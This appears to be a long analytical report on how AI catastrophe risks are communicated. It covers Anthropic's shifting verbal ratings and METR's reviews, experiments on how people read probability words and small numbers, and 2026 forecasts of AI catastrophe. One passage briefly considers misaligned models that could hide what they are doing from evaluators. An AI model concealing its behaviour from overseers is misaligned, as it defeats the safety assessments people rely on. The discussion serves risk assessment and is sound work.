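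The two labels are also easy to mix up. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which describes the models' abilities and safety tests, originally called the alignment risk "low" in its summary and "very low" in a later section. On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to "very low". Seven weeks later, the August report rated the misalignment risk from Anthropic's models "low".

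### What METR's agreement means

METR reviewed Anthropic's February rating of "very low" risk from automated research and found the evidence inadequate. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy for its best model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the small sample and to how Anthropic framed the questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before automating it fully.

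METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a whole field.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August rating for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They describe the review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed no conclusions.

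Outside agreement is valuable, but less so when assessors agree only on a word. One assessor could think the yearly chance of catastrophe was 1 in 100 and another could think it was 1 in 100,000, and both could sign a report that called it "low". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says AI companies' claims about risk and safety are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations but was giving her own views, thinks the most urgent need is for far more published evidence. Stating the risk as a number would make it easier to see what that evidence had to show, though it would not supply the evidence itself.

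### Multiplying words

Vague words cause more trouble when they are steps in a calculation. In August, Anthropic split the risk from each kind of misalignment into three quantities:

risk = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of that harm that nobody prevents.

The formula is sound, but Anthropic filled it in with words instead of numbers. It judged severe, unnoticed misalignment across a wide range of a model's behaviour to be "very unlikely", and thought people were "somewhat likely" to prevent the resulting catastrophe. The table gives two possible readings of these phrases, using invented numbers.

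| Quantity | Lower reading | Higher reading |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the misalignment ("very unlikely") | 1% | 10% |
| Deaths if nobody prevents the harm ("catastrophic") | 1 million | 5 million |
| Share of the harm not prevented ("somewhat likely to be mitigated") | 20% | 40% |
| Expected deaths | 2,000 | 200,000 |

The differences in each row look minor, but multiplied together they make the higher estimate 100 times the lower one. At 10 million dollars per life, eliminating the risk would be worth up to 20 billion dollars on the lower reading and up to 2 trillion on the higher one. Even the 10% figure is a reasonable reading of the words, since American intelligence analysts use "very unlikely" for anything from 5% to 20%.

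Anthropic gave four arguments for calling the misalignment "very unlikely". It concluded from two of them that the misalignment was "unlikely" and from the other two that it was "somewhat unlikely". Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. But Anthropic acknowledged that many of its claims would fail if its models could easily hide what they are doing. Readers cannot tell from the words how much each argument adds to the others.

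Risk ratings given in words are also hard to add up, so readers can't check a total as they could with numbers. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment that someone deliberately builds into a model as "low". Mowshowitz points out that the total risk must then be at least "low", because a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. Anthropic could reply that "very low" described only misalignment that arises by accident.

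### What experiments found

In a classic example from 1951, CIA officials wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "should be considered a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, one of those responsible for the estimate, what odds they had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which surprised the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

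Kent described the episode in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) and proposed a fixed scale on which "almost certainly not", for example, would mean 7%, give or take about 5 points. Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) describes a later test with 23 NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports. The officers read sentences that were identical except for the phrase expressing probability, and gave a percentage for each. They largely agreed about "better than even" but disagreed widely about other phrases.

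These were small groups, but much larger studies have examined the language of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The panel uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90%, "likely" for above 66%, "unlikely" for below 33% and "very unlikely" for below 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) had 223 people read 13 sentences from the panel's reports and estimate the probability each was meant to convey. Some people saw only the words, some could also consult the panel's table of definitions, and others saw a numerical range in the sentence itself.

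People's estimates were consistently closer to 50% than the panel intended. They read "very likely" as less likely than it was meant to be, and "very unlikely" as more likely. The table of definitions did little to correct this. Estimates also varied with people's views on climate change. If the same is true of AI, a minister who worries about catastrophe may read "very low" differently from one who dismisses the worry, even before either has looked at any evidence.

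*The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) reports a similar experiment with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Everywhere, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so translation is unlikely to be the main problem. Adding numerical ranges to the sentences brought the estimates closer to the official meanings. However, the lowest term in these experiments meant "below 10%", so the results don't show how people distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000.

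### Severity and direction

The meaning of a probability word also depends on what it describes. *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (Weber and Hilton, 1990) asked people to put numbers on phrases that a doctor might use about various medical conditions. People gave higher numbers when they thought the condition was common and, after allowing for this, tended to give higher numbers when it was more serious. *Communicating Environmental Risks* (Harris and Corner, 2011) found the same effect of severity in three studies, including with terms from the IPCC.

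One explanation is that people expect others to soften bad news. In *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006), Bonnefon and Villejoubert had people imagine a doctor telling them they would "possibly" develop a condition, either insomnia or deafness. People thought the doctor meant a higher probability for deafness, because they were more likely to suspect that the doctor said "possibly" to be tactful. Readers could easily suspect a company of softening its description of its own product's dangers.

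An AI catastrophe would be extremely serious and unprecedented. Its seriousness should raise the probability that readers take "very low" to mean, while its rarity should lower it, and these experiments don't show which effect would be stronger. A company therefore can't assume that readers will take "very low" to mean the same probability for an AI catastrophe as for, say, the risk of a minor operation.

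Words can also affect decisions without changing the probability people have in mind. Teigen and Brun (1999), in *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions*, asked people whether a friend with migraines should try a new treatment. About nine in ten recommended it when told there was "some possibility" that it would help, but only about a third did when told this was "quite uncertain". Yet people thought the two phrases meant roughly the same probability, around 30%. "Some possibility" draws attention to the chance that the treatment will work, and "quite uncertain" to the chance that it won't.

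In Anthropic's phrase "very low but not negligible", "very low" suggests reasons to relax, and "not negligible" suggests reasons to keep taking precautions. In February, Anthropic left out "not negligible" when it rated the risk from automated research. A careful reader might conclude that this risk was negligible, or that the writers had merely varied their wording.

"Unlikely" can even suggest that something has never happened. In *Improbable Outcomes* (2013), Teigen, Juanchich and Riege showed people how long a sample of laptop batteries had lasted and asked them to complete a sentence about how long a battery was unlikely to last. Many chose a duration outside the range of the sample, although some durations within it were rare enough to be called unlikely. No AI catastrophe of the kind in the risk reports has ever happened, so "unlikely" in this sense applies to all of them and cannot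 help anyone rank them.

### "Common" and "rare" side effects

Medicine has the closest evidence on small probabilities, because drug leaflets have to describe harms that affect very few people. European guidelines use "common" for side effects in 1–10% of patients, "uncommon" for 0.1–1%, "rare" for 0.01–0.1%, and "very rare" for anything below that.

*Comparison of Two Methods of Presenting Risk Information to Patients about the Side Effects of Medicines* (Knapp, Raynor and Berry, 2004) reports a test of two of these words on 120 patients at a heart clinic who took statins. Some patients read that a side effect was "common" or "rare", while others read the percentage. All of them then estimated how likely the side effect was.

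| Side effect | Actual rate | Average estimate from the word | Average estimate from the percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constipation ("common") | 2.5% | 34.2% | 8.1% |
| Pancreatitis ("rare") | 0.04% | 18% | 2.1% |

The word "rare" led patients to overestimate the risk of pancreatitis 450-fold on average. A few very high guesses can pull up an average, so the typical patient's estimate may have been closer to the true risk. Professional training does not fully prevent such errors. *Comprehension of the Description of Side Effects in Drug Information Leaflets* (Ziegler, Hadlak and colleagues, 2013) reports a survey of German doctors, pharmacists and lawyers, most of whom thought "common" in a drug leaflet meant something far more frequent than the official definition.

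Printing the percentage helped a lot, but patients who had just read 0.04% still gave an average estimate about 50 times too high. Some may reasonably have been estimating their own risk instead of the average patient's. Even so, giving a number corrects only part of the error when the probability is so small.

If ministers respond to AI risks as these patients did, "very low" will alarm them more than its writers intended. This is a problem even for someone who wants more caution, because the patients also greatly underestimated the difference between the two risks. Their error was much larger for the rare side effect than for the common one. The actual rates differ by a factor of about 60, while the estimates based on words differ by a factor of less than two. A minister who made the same mistake would see too little difference between events A and C in the illustrative case.

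### Do fixed scales help?

Intelligence agencies eventually adopted scales like Kent's. American analysts follow *Intelligence Community Directive 203* (2015), which defines seven levels of likelihood, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). British analysts use a probability yardstick, which starts with "remote chance" (up to 5%), followed by "highly unlikely" (10–20%). The yardstick has gaps between its ranges so that analysts do not have to worry about whether a probability is 9% or 11%.

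A scale gives writers a common meaning for each phrase, but it helps only those readers who know the scale. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal Probabilities: Very Likely to Be Somewhat More Confusing than Numbers*, tested the American scale on 924 people. Some saw the numerical range in brackets after each phrase. Others could open a table of definitions or hover over the phrase to see the range, and a control group saw only words. On average, 66% of answers matched the official meaning when the range was in brackets, compared with 32% for words alone. The table and the hover text did not help much. A glossary at the back of a risk report probably wouldn't either.

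The intelligence scales also lack separate terms for probabilities as low as those of rare catastrophes. The table applies five scales to the one-year probabilities in the illustrative case. One comes from *Cancer: Science and Society and the Communication of Risk* (1996), in which Kenneth Calman, then England's chief medical officer, proposed standard words for the chance that a person dies or has an adverse reaction in a year.

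| Scale | A (2%) | B (0.1%) | C (0.001%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| American intelligence | "Almost no chance" | No term | No term |
| British intelligence | "Remote chance" | "Remote chance" | "Remote chance" |
| IPCC | "Very unlikely" | "Exceptionally unlikely" | "Exceptionally unlikely" |
| European side effects | "Common" | "Uncommon" | "Very rare" |
| Calman | "High" | Between "low" and "moderate" | Between "minimal" and "very low" |

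On the British scale, all three events are a "remote chance", although A is 2,000 times as likely as C. Using one term for all three is reasonable in most intelligence work, where few analysts could defend a distinction between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. But the distinction matters for catastrophes, as it did for the lowest likelihood band of the risk matrix. The IPCC's lowest term covers everything below 1%, so it applies to both B and C but not to A.

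The medical scales distinguish all three because doctors have data on millions of patients. On Calman's scale, "very low" means between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. If Anthropic had used this definition, the August change would have meant roughly a tenfold increase, since "low" covers the next tenfold range. But someone who took "very low" to mean what American intelligence analysts mean by "very unlikely" would think of at least 5%, which is 500 times the top of Calman's range.

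A developer could borrow the tenfold steps from medicine but should be careful with the words. Calling A a "common" accident would sound absurd. "Very low risk" is also an odd name for a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing a million people, because it leaves out the deaths. It would be clearer to write "very unlikely" for the probability, describe the harm separately and give numbers for both.

### The case for words

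Kent met a lot of resistance from colleagues he called "poets", who thought numbers would give readers a false idea of how much analysts knew. They had a point, because if Anthropic announced that the chance of catastrophe was 1 in 40,000, many people would assume someone had measured it. The summary of the Reactor Safety Study created the same false impression.

Describing a risk in words instead of numbers can also be the honest way to report disagreement. In August, Anthropic wrote about automated research that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood", and said only that very large impacts were "at least plausible" once AI could automate nearly all of the work. If staff estimates differed by a factor of a thousand, publishing their average as the company's estimate would have misled readers.

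Another advantage is that people notice when a word changes. After the move from "very low" to "low", Axios put the rising risk in its headline. Fewer people might have paid attention if the estimate had gone from 0.02% to 0.05%.

Vagueness is also convenient for the writer. No single event could prove "very low" wrong, and a company can keep using the same phrase while its estimate rises several times over. An Anthropic assessment of one model called the risk "very low" but higher than for previous models. The comparison helps, but readers still can't tell whether the risk rose by 10% or tenfold. *Verbal versus Numerical Probabilities* (Erev and Cohen, 1990) describes a "preference paradox", in which people who give an estimate prefer words but people who receive one prefer numbers.

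There is also evidence that numerical probabilities contain information even when they come from judgment. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) analysed 888,328 forecasts from a tournament about world politics. Rounding the forecasts to the categories that analysts commonly express in words made them less accurate. This is strong evidence against replacing 15% with "unlikely", but it is weaker for AI catastrophes. Forecasters in the tournament could learn from questions that resolved within months, while people who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe get no such feedback.

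The worry about false precision applies mainly to single numbers. A company can instead give a range that reflects its uncertainty. For an event that would kill a million people, it could write "very unlikely (between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 over the next year)". That implies between 10 and 1,000 expected deaths a year. The range is huge, but a board could still use it. At $10 million per life, a precaution that prevented the event would be worth buying at $50 million a year even if the risk were at the bottom of the range, and would be too expensive at $20 billion a year even if the risk were at the top.

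## How do people respond to very small probabilities and very large losses?

A board that reads "1 in 100,000" instead of "very low" still has to decide how much weight to give that chance. Some people give a rare disaster far more weight than its probability justifies, and others treat it as impossible. How a specialist writes the number, and the period it covers, can move the same reader from one error towards the other.

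### Overweighting and rounding to zero

The best-known explanation is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. Someone who follows the cost-loss rule multiplies each loss by its probability. In prospect theory, people multiply it by a decision weight instead. The weight depends partly on how people perceive the probability, as *Rediscovering Risk* explains. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated the weights from students' choices between gambles, using the formula

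w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ).

Here p is the stated probability, w(p) is its weight, and γ sets the amount of distortion. If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. If γ is somewhat below 1, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little. For losses, Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.69, which gives a 1% chance a weight of about 4%. The table applies the formula to the illustrative case.

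| Event | Yearly probability | Weight | Weight divided by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 6.2% | 3 |
| B | 0.1% | 0.84% | 8 |
| C | 0.001% | 0.035% | 35 |

The weights for B and C are extrapolations, because none of the students' gambles had a probability below 1%. If the weights are accurate, a reader would worry too much about C, which would account for 95% of the weighted deaths instead of 82%. The reader would also react too little to news about C, because a tenfold rise in its probability would raise its weight only about fivefold.

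The formula never gives a possible event a weight of zero. In the 1979 theory, people first simplify the choice, and at that stage they may drop outcomes that seem too unlikely to matter. Kahneman and Tversky therefore expected people either to ignore very unlikely events or to overweight them. The evidence supports this, but the theory doesn't specify which events people will drop, so it can't predict whether a given board will ignore C or overweight it.

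*Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) describes an insurance experiment in which people would pay little or nothing to insure against a loss whose probability was below some threshold, but far more than the expected loss when the probability was above it. The average bid can hide this split. If nine people bid nothing and the tenth bids ten times the expected loss, the average bid equals the expected loss, although nobody bid close to that amount.

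Companies can also make the mistake of treating the probability of a terrible accident as practically zero. *High Stakes Decision Making* gives chemical firms before the 1984 Bhopal disaster as an example. Managers may not even look for the probability. Sunstein cites a study in which people making imaginary business decisions rarely asked for probabilities.

One person can sensibly round a very small risk to zero. Sunstein points out that someone facing a 1 in 500,000 risk of death may reasonably ignore it, but a regulator should pay attention if 200 million people face it, since about 400 of them would be expected to die. Event C is a more extreme case. Its ten expected deaths a year, spread over the whole world, give each person about a 1 in 800 million chance of dying from it each year. That chance is too small for anyone to worry about, but under the assumptions in the first section,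 preventing C is worth 100 million dollars a year.

People also place extra value on eliminating a risk entirely. Sunstein reports that people are much less enthusiastic about cutting a probability from 0.04 to 0.03 than from 0.01 to zero, though the reduction is the same size. Eliminating B would be worth 20 million dollars a year and would let a company announce that one danger was gone. Cutting C's probability by 90 percent would be worth 90 million dollars a year, but the company would have to admit that a million people might still die.

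### Judging a chemical plant

The most relevant experiments on small probabilities are in *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman, 2001). The researchers told people the chance of a serious accident at a chemical plant and tested whether their answers changed with it. According to Sunstein, the average amount that people would pay for insurance was the same whether the chance was 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. It was also about the same for risks of 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000. In both comparisons, the largest risk was about 100 times the smallest.

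Each person saw only one risk, which probably explains much of the result. Almost anyone who sees 1 in 100,000 next to 1 in 10 million knows which is worse, but someone who sees just one of them has little idea whether it is high or low for a chemical plant. Psychologists call this a problem of evaluability. People have the same difficulty judging whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a dictionary until they see another dictionary that has 20,000.

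Showing people several risks at once helps them rank the risks but doesn't ensure that they react in proportion. In one British study that Sunstein describes, people would pay only 20% more to reduce the risk of a serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000. They should have been willing to pay nearly three times as much, because the reduction was three times as large. In an earlier study, more than 40% of people did not change their answers when the probability of death changed by a large amount.

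Kunreuther and colleagues also compared the plant's risk with more familiar ones, such as the risk of a fatal car accident. They concluded that people need fairly rich context to judge differences between low probabilities, and that the comparisons should be scenarios at known points on the probability scale, so that people can use their own feelings about those scenarios to judge the new risk. For example, readers who already have a sense of how dangerous two kinds of driving are can judge the plant's risk by learning that it lies between them.

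There is some doubt about which comparisons to use. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2021) tested ways of telling people their chance of dying if they caught the virus, in studies with 5,520 participants in Britain. It recommends showing the risks of several imaginary people of different ages and states of health, so that readers can place themselves in the range. Participants found it less helpful to learn their chances of dying from other causes. The two sets of findings are compatible if the best comparison is the same kind of harm at a different level of risk. However, how helpful people find a comparison is a different measure from how well they judge risks with it.

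Comparing an AI catastrophe with driving could mislead. A fatal car accident kills a few people, and a driver's risk of one comes mostly from their own trips, whereas Event C kills a million people at once, most of whom had no say in it. It might be better to compare Event C with other events that could kill a million people, such as a severe pandemic, and to give the probability of each and, unlike the Reactor Safety Study's graphs, the strength of the evidence for it.

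### Percentages and counts

A frequency format states a probability as a count, such as 20 out of 100 instead of 20%. The two are mathematically equal but can lead to different decisions. *Violence risk assessment and risk communication* (Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor, 2000) reports experiments in which mental health clinicians judged whether a hospital should discharge a patient who might become violent. When they read that similar patients had a 20% chance of committing violence, about 21% of them refused to discharge the patient. When they read that 20 out of every 100 such patients would do so, 41% refused. The format made this difference even though the clinicians were experienced professionals making a judgment within their own field.

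Slovic and colleagues think counts produce more frightening images than percentages do. A 20% chance describes one patient who will probably be harmless, while "20 out of 100" brings to mind 20 people who attack someone. The follow-up *Communicating Violence Risk* explains that if this is right, a vivid description of the violence should also make clinicians more cautious.

The broader claim that fear makes people neglect probability has mixed support. Sunstein relies heavily on an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in which people said what they would pay to avoid a chance of either losing $20 or getting a painful electric shock. When the chance of losing the cash rose from 1% to 99%, the median payment rose from $1 to $18. For the shock, it rose only from $7 to $10. This suggests that when an outcome is frightening enough, people will pay almost as much to avoid a remote chance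 of it as to avoid a near certainty.

However, Many Labs 2, a 2018 project that repeated 28 psychology experiments with thousands of people, failed to replicate another result from the same paper. Rottenstreich and Hsee had found that most people preferred $50 to a kiss from their favourite film star when they were sure to get whichever they chose, but preferred the kiss when they had only a 1% chance of getting their choice. The project didn't repeat the shock experiment. Still, there is weaker evidence that frightening outcomes make people indifferent to probability than that people barely distinguish between very small probabilities, which several research groups have found with ordinary risks.

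### Bigger numbers feel riskier

People also tend to judge a risk as greater when the same rate is stated in larger numbers, an effect psychologists call ratio bias. Yamagishi (1997) had people rate the danger of 11 well-known causes of death, with the death rate given sometimes per 100 people and sometimes per 10,000. Bonner and Newell (2008) recount in *How to make a risk seem riskier* that the ratings were consistently higher with 10,000. People even rated cancer as riskier when it killed "1,286 out of 10,000 people" than when it killed "24.14 out of 100 people", although the second rate is almost twice the first. They seem to have focused on the number of deaths and made too little allowance for the total number of people.

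The effect also appears in hypothetical medical choices. In another study that Bonner and Newell describe, people would accept a treatment with up to a 37.1% chance of death when they read the risk as deaths per 100 patients, but only up to 17.6% when they read it as deaths per 1,000.

Bonner and Newell tested whether people make the same mistake with time. They told 48 students how many Australians die from each of 11 causes, either per day or per year, and asked them to rate each cause from 0 to 25. A week later, the students rated the other version. The average rating was 14.5 for yearly figures and 13.2 for daily ones, even though 100 cancer deaths a day is the same rate as 36,500 a year. The difference was modest, and 18 of the 48 students gave higher ratings to the daily figures.

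The "1-in-X" effect, discussed by Pighin (2023), seems to work against ratio bias. People judge a chance to be higher when it is written with a numerator of 1, such as 1 in 200, than when it is written as 5 in 1,000. Under ratio bias, 5 in 1,000 would seem higher. The difference may depend on how researchers ask the question. Studies of the 1-in-X effect had mostly shown each person one format at one level of probability, while ratio bias has often appeared when people compare options. A board might therefore react differently to the same fraction depending on whether it appears alone or beside others.

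Freeman and colleagues covered a wider range of probabilities, from 0.01% to 20%. People judged the same risk to be lowest when it was given as a percentage, higher as a count out of 100, then higher as a count out of 1,000, and highest as "1 in X". The effects were generally small. Freeman and colleagues recommend using mostly percentages but adding a count out of 10,000, because the two formats shift perceptions in different directions.

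Most of these studies used probabilities far above those of rare catastrophes. The clinicians' 20% is 20,000 times C's probability, and the lowest risk that Freeman and colleagues tested is ten times C's. A specialist could write C's probability as 0.001%, 1 in 100,000 or 10 in a million. The experiments suggest that the percentage would seem least alarming, but they don't show by how much, or which version would give readers the most accurate impression. A common denominator would at least make the three events easy to compare. Out of every 100,000 years, A would happen in 2,000, B in 100 and C in one.

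### One year or thirty

A flood with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 26% chance of happening at least once in 30 years, so the stated probability depends on the period chosen. *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication* (Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher, 2006) reports two studies in which people who read about the flood risk over a longer period, such as 30 years, perceived more danger than people who read about the risk over one year.

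Sunstein cites a study in which 90% of people said they would not wear a seatbelt when told that the chance of dying on each trip was 0.00000025, or 1 in 4 million. Over 40,000 trips, roughly two a day for 55 years, the chance of dying is about 1%.

Describing a risk over a longer period can also change what people do with their own money. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, ran six experiments in which people could pay a small, certain cost or risk a much larger loss. More people paid for protection when they were shown the chance of at least one loss over many periods instead of the chance of a loss in one period. The effect lasted even when people decided repeatedly and saw the result each time.

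Chaudhry and colleagues tested whether people were responding only to the bigger percentage. A 26% chance of a flood over 30 years means about 1% a year, while 26% over 200 years means only 0.15% a year. Someone who ignored the period would react to both in the same way. The size of the percentage strongly influenced people, but they became less sensitive to it as the period grew longer, so they made some allowance for time.

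The illustrative case shows a problem with using longer periods to draw attention to catastrophes.

| Deaths in a single event | One year | Ten years | Thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 | 2.1% | 19% | 47% |
| At least 2,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| At least 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.03% |

Over ten years, the chance of an event that kills at least 10 people rises from 2.1% to about 19%, which most boards would find hard to ignore. Nearly all of that chance comes from A. The chance of C also rises about tenfold, but only to 0.01%, which may still seem close enough to zero to disregard. Even over a century, it is only 0.1%. If people ignore risks below some threshold, quoting the chance over a longer period mostly draws attention to risks that are already near it.

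A 30-year period makes sense for a house because a mortgage often lasts that long. AI has no such natural period, and a developer could dispute even a ten-year figure because, like a return period, it assumes that the yearly risk stays the same. But a company that reports only the risk until its next report can make almost any danger look small.

### When more deaths stop mattering

People also respond too weakly to the size of a loss, which is called scope neglect. In the classic example, an American survey from the early 1990s, Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to prevent migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000.

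Critics had good reason to attribute part of the result to the survey's wording, which also described the three numbers as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the bird population. People could reasonably have thought that all three losses were minor. Many later surveys found that people would pay more for a larger benefit, though often not in proportion to its size. Complete indifference to scale is probably less common than the bird study suggests, but a weak response to scale is still a problem when one event kills 100,000 times as many people as another.

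Proportions can distract people from the number of lives. *Proportion dominance in valuing lives* describes how people rate a programme that can save 2 out of 4 people more favourably than one that can save 2 out of 112. Some even prefer saving 10 out of 10 people to saving 11 out of 100. In its experiments, people who chose the option that saved fewer lives tended to reflect less and to do worse on a test of numerical skill. Giving a board time to think might therefore reduce the error, although the experiments showed only a correlation.

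The same preference would distort spending on AI safeguards. A safeguard that cut event C's death toll from a million to 900,000 would prevent one expected death a year, while one that stopped event A would prevent only 0.2. Yet the first sounds feeble because it would save only a tenth of the lives at stake, whereas the second would save all 10.

Paul Slovic, Daniel Västfjäll and other psychologists have made a stronger claim, that compassion can fall as the number of victims grows. In experiments they published in 2014, people felt less for two needy children than for one, and were less willing to give. A famous related study by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic in 2007 found that people donated more to one named girl than to a cause described with statistics about millions of hungry people. Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated that experiment in 2023 with about 1,000 participants and found no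 such difference.

The failed replication casts doubt on whether people give more to a single named victim, but it doesn't show that they respond fully to large numbers. Studies of donations are also only indirect evidence about officials, who spend other people's money and may have rules that require them to count lives.

Suppose a reader's concern grows with the square root of the death toll, so that 100 times as many deaths seem only ten times as bad. With accurate probabilities, A would account for more than half of the reader's total concern, and C for about 8% instead of 82%. If the reader also overweighted small probabilities according to Tversky and Kahneman's formula, this second error would partly offset the first, raising C's share to 38%. If the reader instead rounded C's probability to zero, C's share would be zero, however many people it might kill.

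### Forecasts of AI catastrophe

Leaders can now find many probability estimates for AI catastrophe. The main difficulty is that they cover different events over different periods. The table gives some examples from 2026, including two sets from the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people and machines predict the future.

| Forecasters | Event | Period | Probability |
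|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By the end of 2050 | 62% |
| The same panel of experts | More than 10% of humanity dies | By 2050 | 2% |
| AI models | At least 10% of humanity dies | Within 12 months | 0.01% |
| The same AI models | At least 10% of humanity dies | By the end of 2050 | 6% |
| Experts in a separate MIT study | More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or severe intangible harm | By 2030 | At least 10% for each of 18 risks |

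The first figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey conducted in May and June. In the same survey, "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, put the chance of the smaller event at 70%, and members of the public put it at 35%. A headline writer could truthfully report either that experts think a major AI disaster is more likely than not by 2050, or that they see only a 1 in 50 chance of an AI catastrophe by then. The same panel gave both answers, which are consistent because the second is about a larger event, one that would kill more than 800 million people.

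A single definition can cover very different harms. If a life is valued at $10 million, 50 deaths are a loss of $500 million, so $100 billion in damage is 200 times as bad. Events B and C would count as major harm under this definition, but A would not. None of the three would count as a catastrophe under the stricter definition. C kills a million people, but that is only about one person in 8,000 worldwide.

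The MIT figures look far more alarming. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey of 272 specialists from 37 countries. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if companies and governments took no extra precautions. Even with practical, affordable precautions, they gave all 24 a chance above 5%.

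A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year, roughly 30 times the yearly rate that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave for the catastrophe in their own study. But the MIT study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused $100 billion in damage or led to the collapse of privacy, even if nobody died. MIT argues that most established systems for managing risk would consider a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years intolerable. That may well be true of a million deaths, but it is less obviously true of $100 billion in damage, which is equivalent to 10,000 deaths at $10 million per life.

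The period that a probability covers can change the impression just as much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the experts' median estimates for a catastrophe caused by AI are 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. Spread evenly over the years, all three are about 0.07% or 0.08% a year. The experiments on floods suggest that an official who hears 5% will be more worried than one who hears 0.3%, even though the yearly risk is nearly the same.

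The AI models' forecasts spread the risk less evenly over time. The Forecasting Research Institute takes the median of estimates from four leading models. In September 2026 the median was 0.01% for the next 12 months and 0.47% by the end of 2030. The average yearly risk after the first year, through 2030, would therefore be about 14 times the risk in the first year. Multiplying the first year's figure by the number of years would badly understate the forecast risk. Dividing the 6% for 2050 by 24 would give 0.25% a year, which is 25 times the forecast for the first year.

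The models' estimates for 2050 also varied, from 1.5% to 7.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute had found in July that a model matched superforecasters on the institute's general forecasting test. That is a good reason to take the estimates seriously, though no such test can check forecasts of an unprecedented disaster decades ahead.

Personal estimates from chief executives are even harder to interpret. At an Axios event in September 2025, Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes that people survive. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that figure as his estimate of the chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, has put the chance that AI ends humanity at 10% or 20%, without giving a clear period. These figures get a lot of attention because they are large and come from people who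 build the technology. But nobody can check them or compare them with the experts' 2% without a defined event and a date.

The median expert's estimate of a 0.07% yearly chance that at least 800 million people are killed implies at least 560,000 expected deaths a year, compared with 12.2 in the illustrative case. Someone who rounded 0.07% to zero would ignore all of these deaths. The estimate may be far off, but even if the true probability were 1,000 times lower, the expected deaths would still be more than 40 times those in the illustrative case.

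All of these forecasts describe the total risk from everybody's AI, but an executive deciding whether to release one model needs to know how much that release would change the risk. The closest the forecasts come to this is a comparison between slow and rapid AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress was slow and 1% if it was rapid. By 2050 the figures were 1% and 5%. The institute described the difference as a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050, but the increase by 2030 is more than twelvefold.

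Suppose a company's decision to delay a model lowered the chance of the rapid scenario by one percentage point and raised the chance of the slow one by the same amount. If the pace of progress causes the difference between the experts' two estimates, the delay would make a catastrophe by 2030 less likely by 0.0092 percentage points, or about 1 in 11,000. Few readers would feel much about a change that small, but it means more than 70,000 fewer expected deaths.

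## How should doubt about the estimate itself be shown?

Every probability of an AI catastrophe, including the experts' 2% by 2050, could be wrong. Second-order uncertainty is doubt about whether a stated probability is right. It matters most when the probability is tiny, because the chance that experts made a mistake can be far larger than the chance of disaster they calculated.

### Chance and doubt

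Nobody can predict how a fair coin will land, however much they study it. If the coin is bent, people also don't know its chance of landing heads, but they can learn that by tossing it a few hundred times. Statisticians call the luck of the toss aleatory uncertainty and ignorance about the coin epistemic uncertainty.

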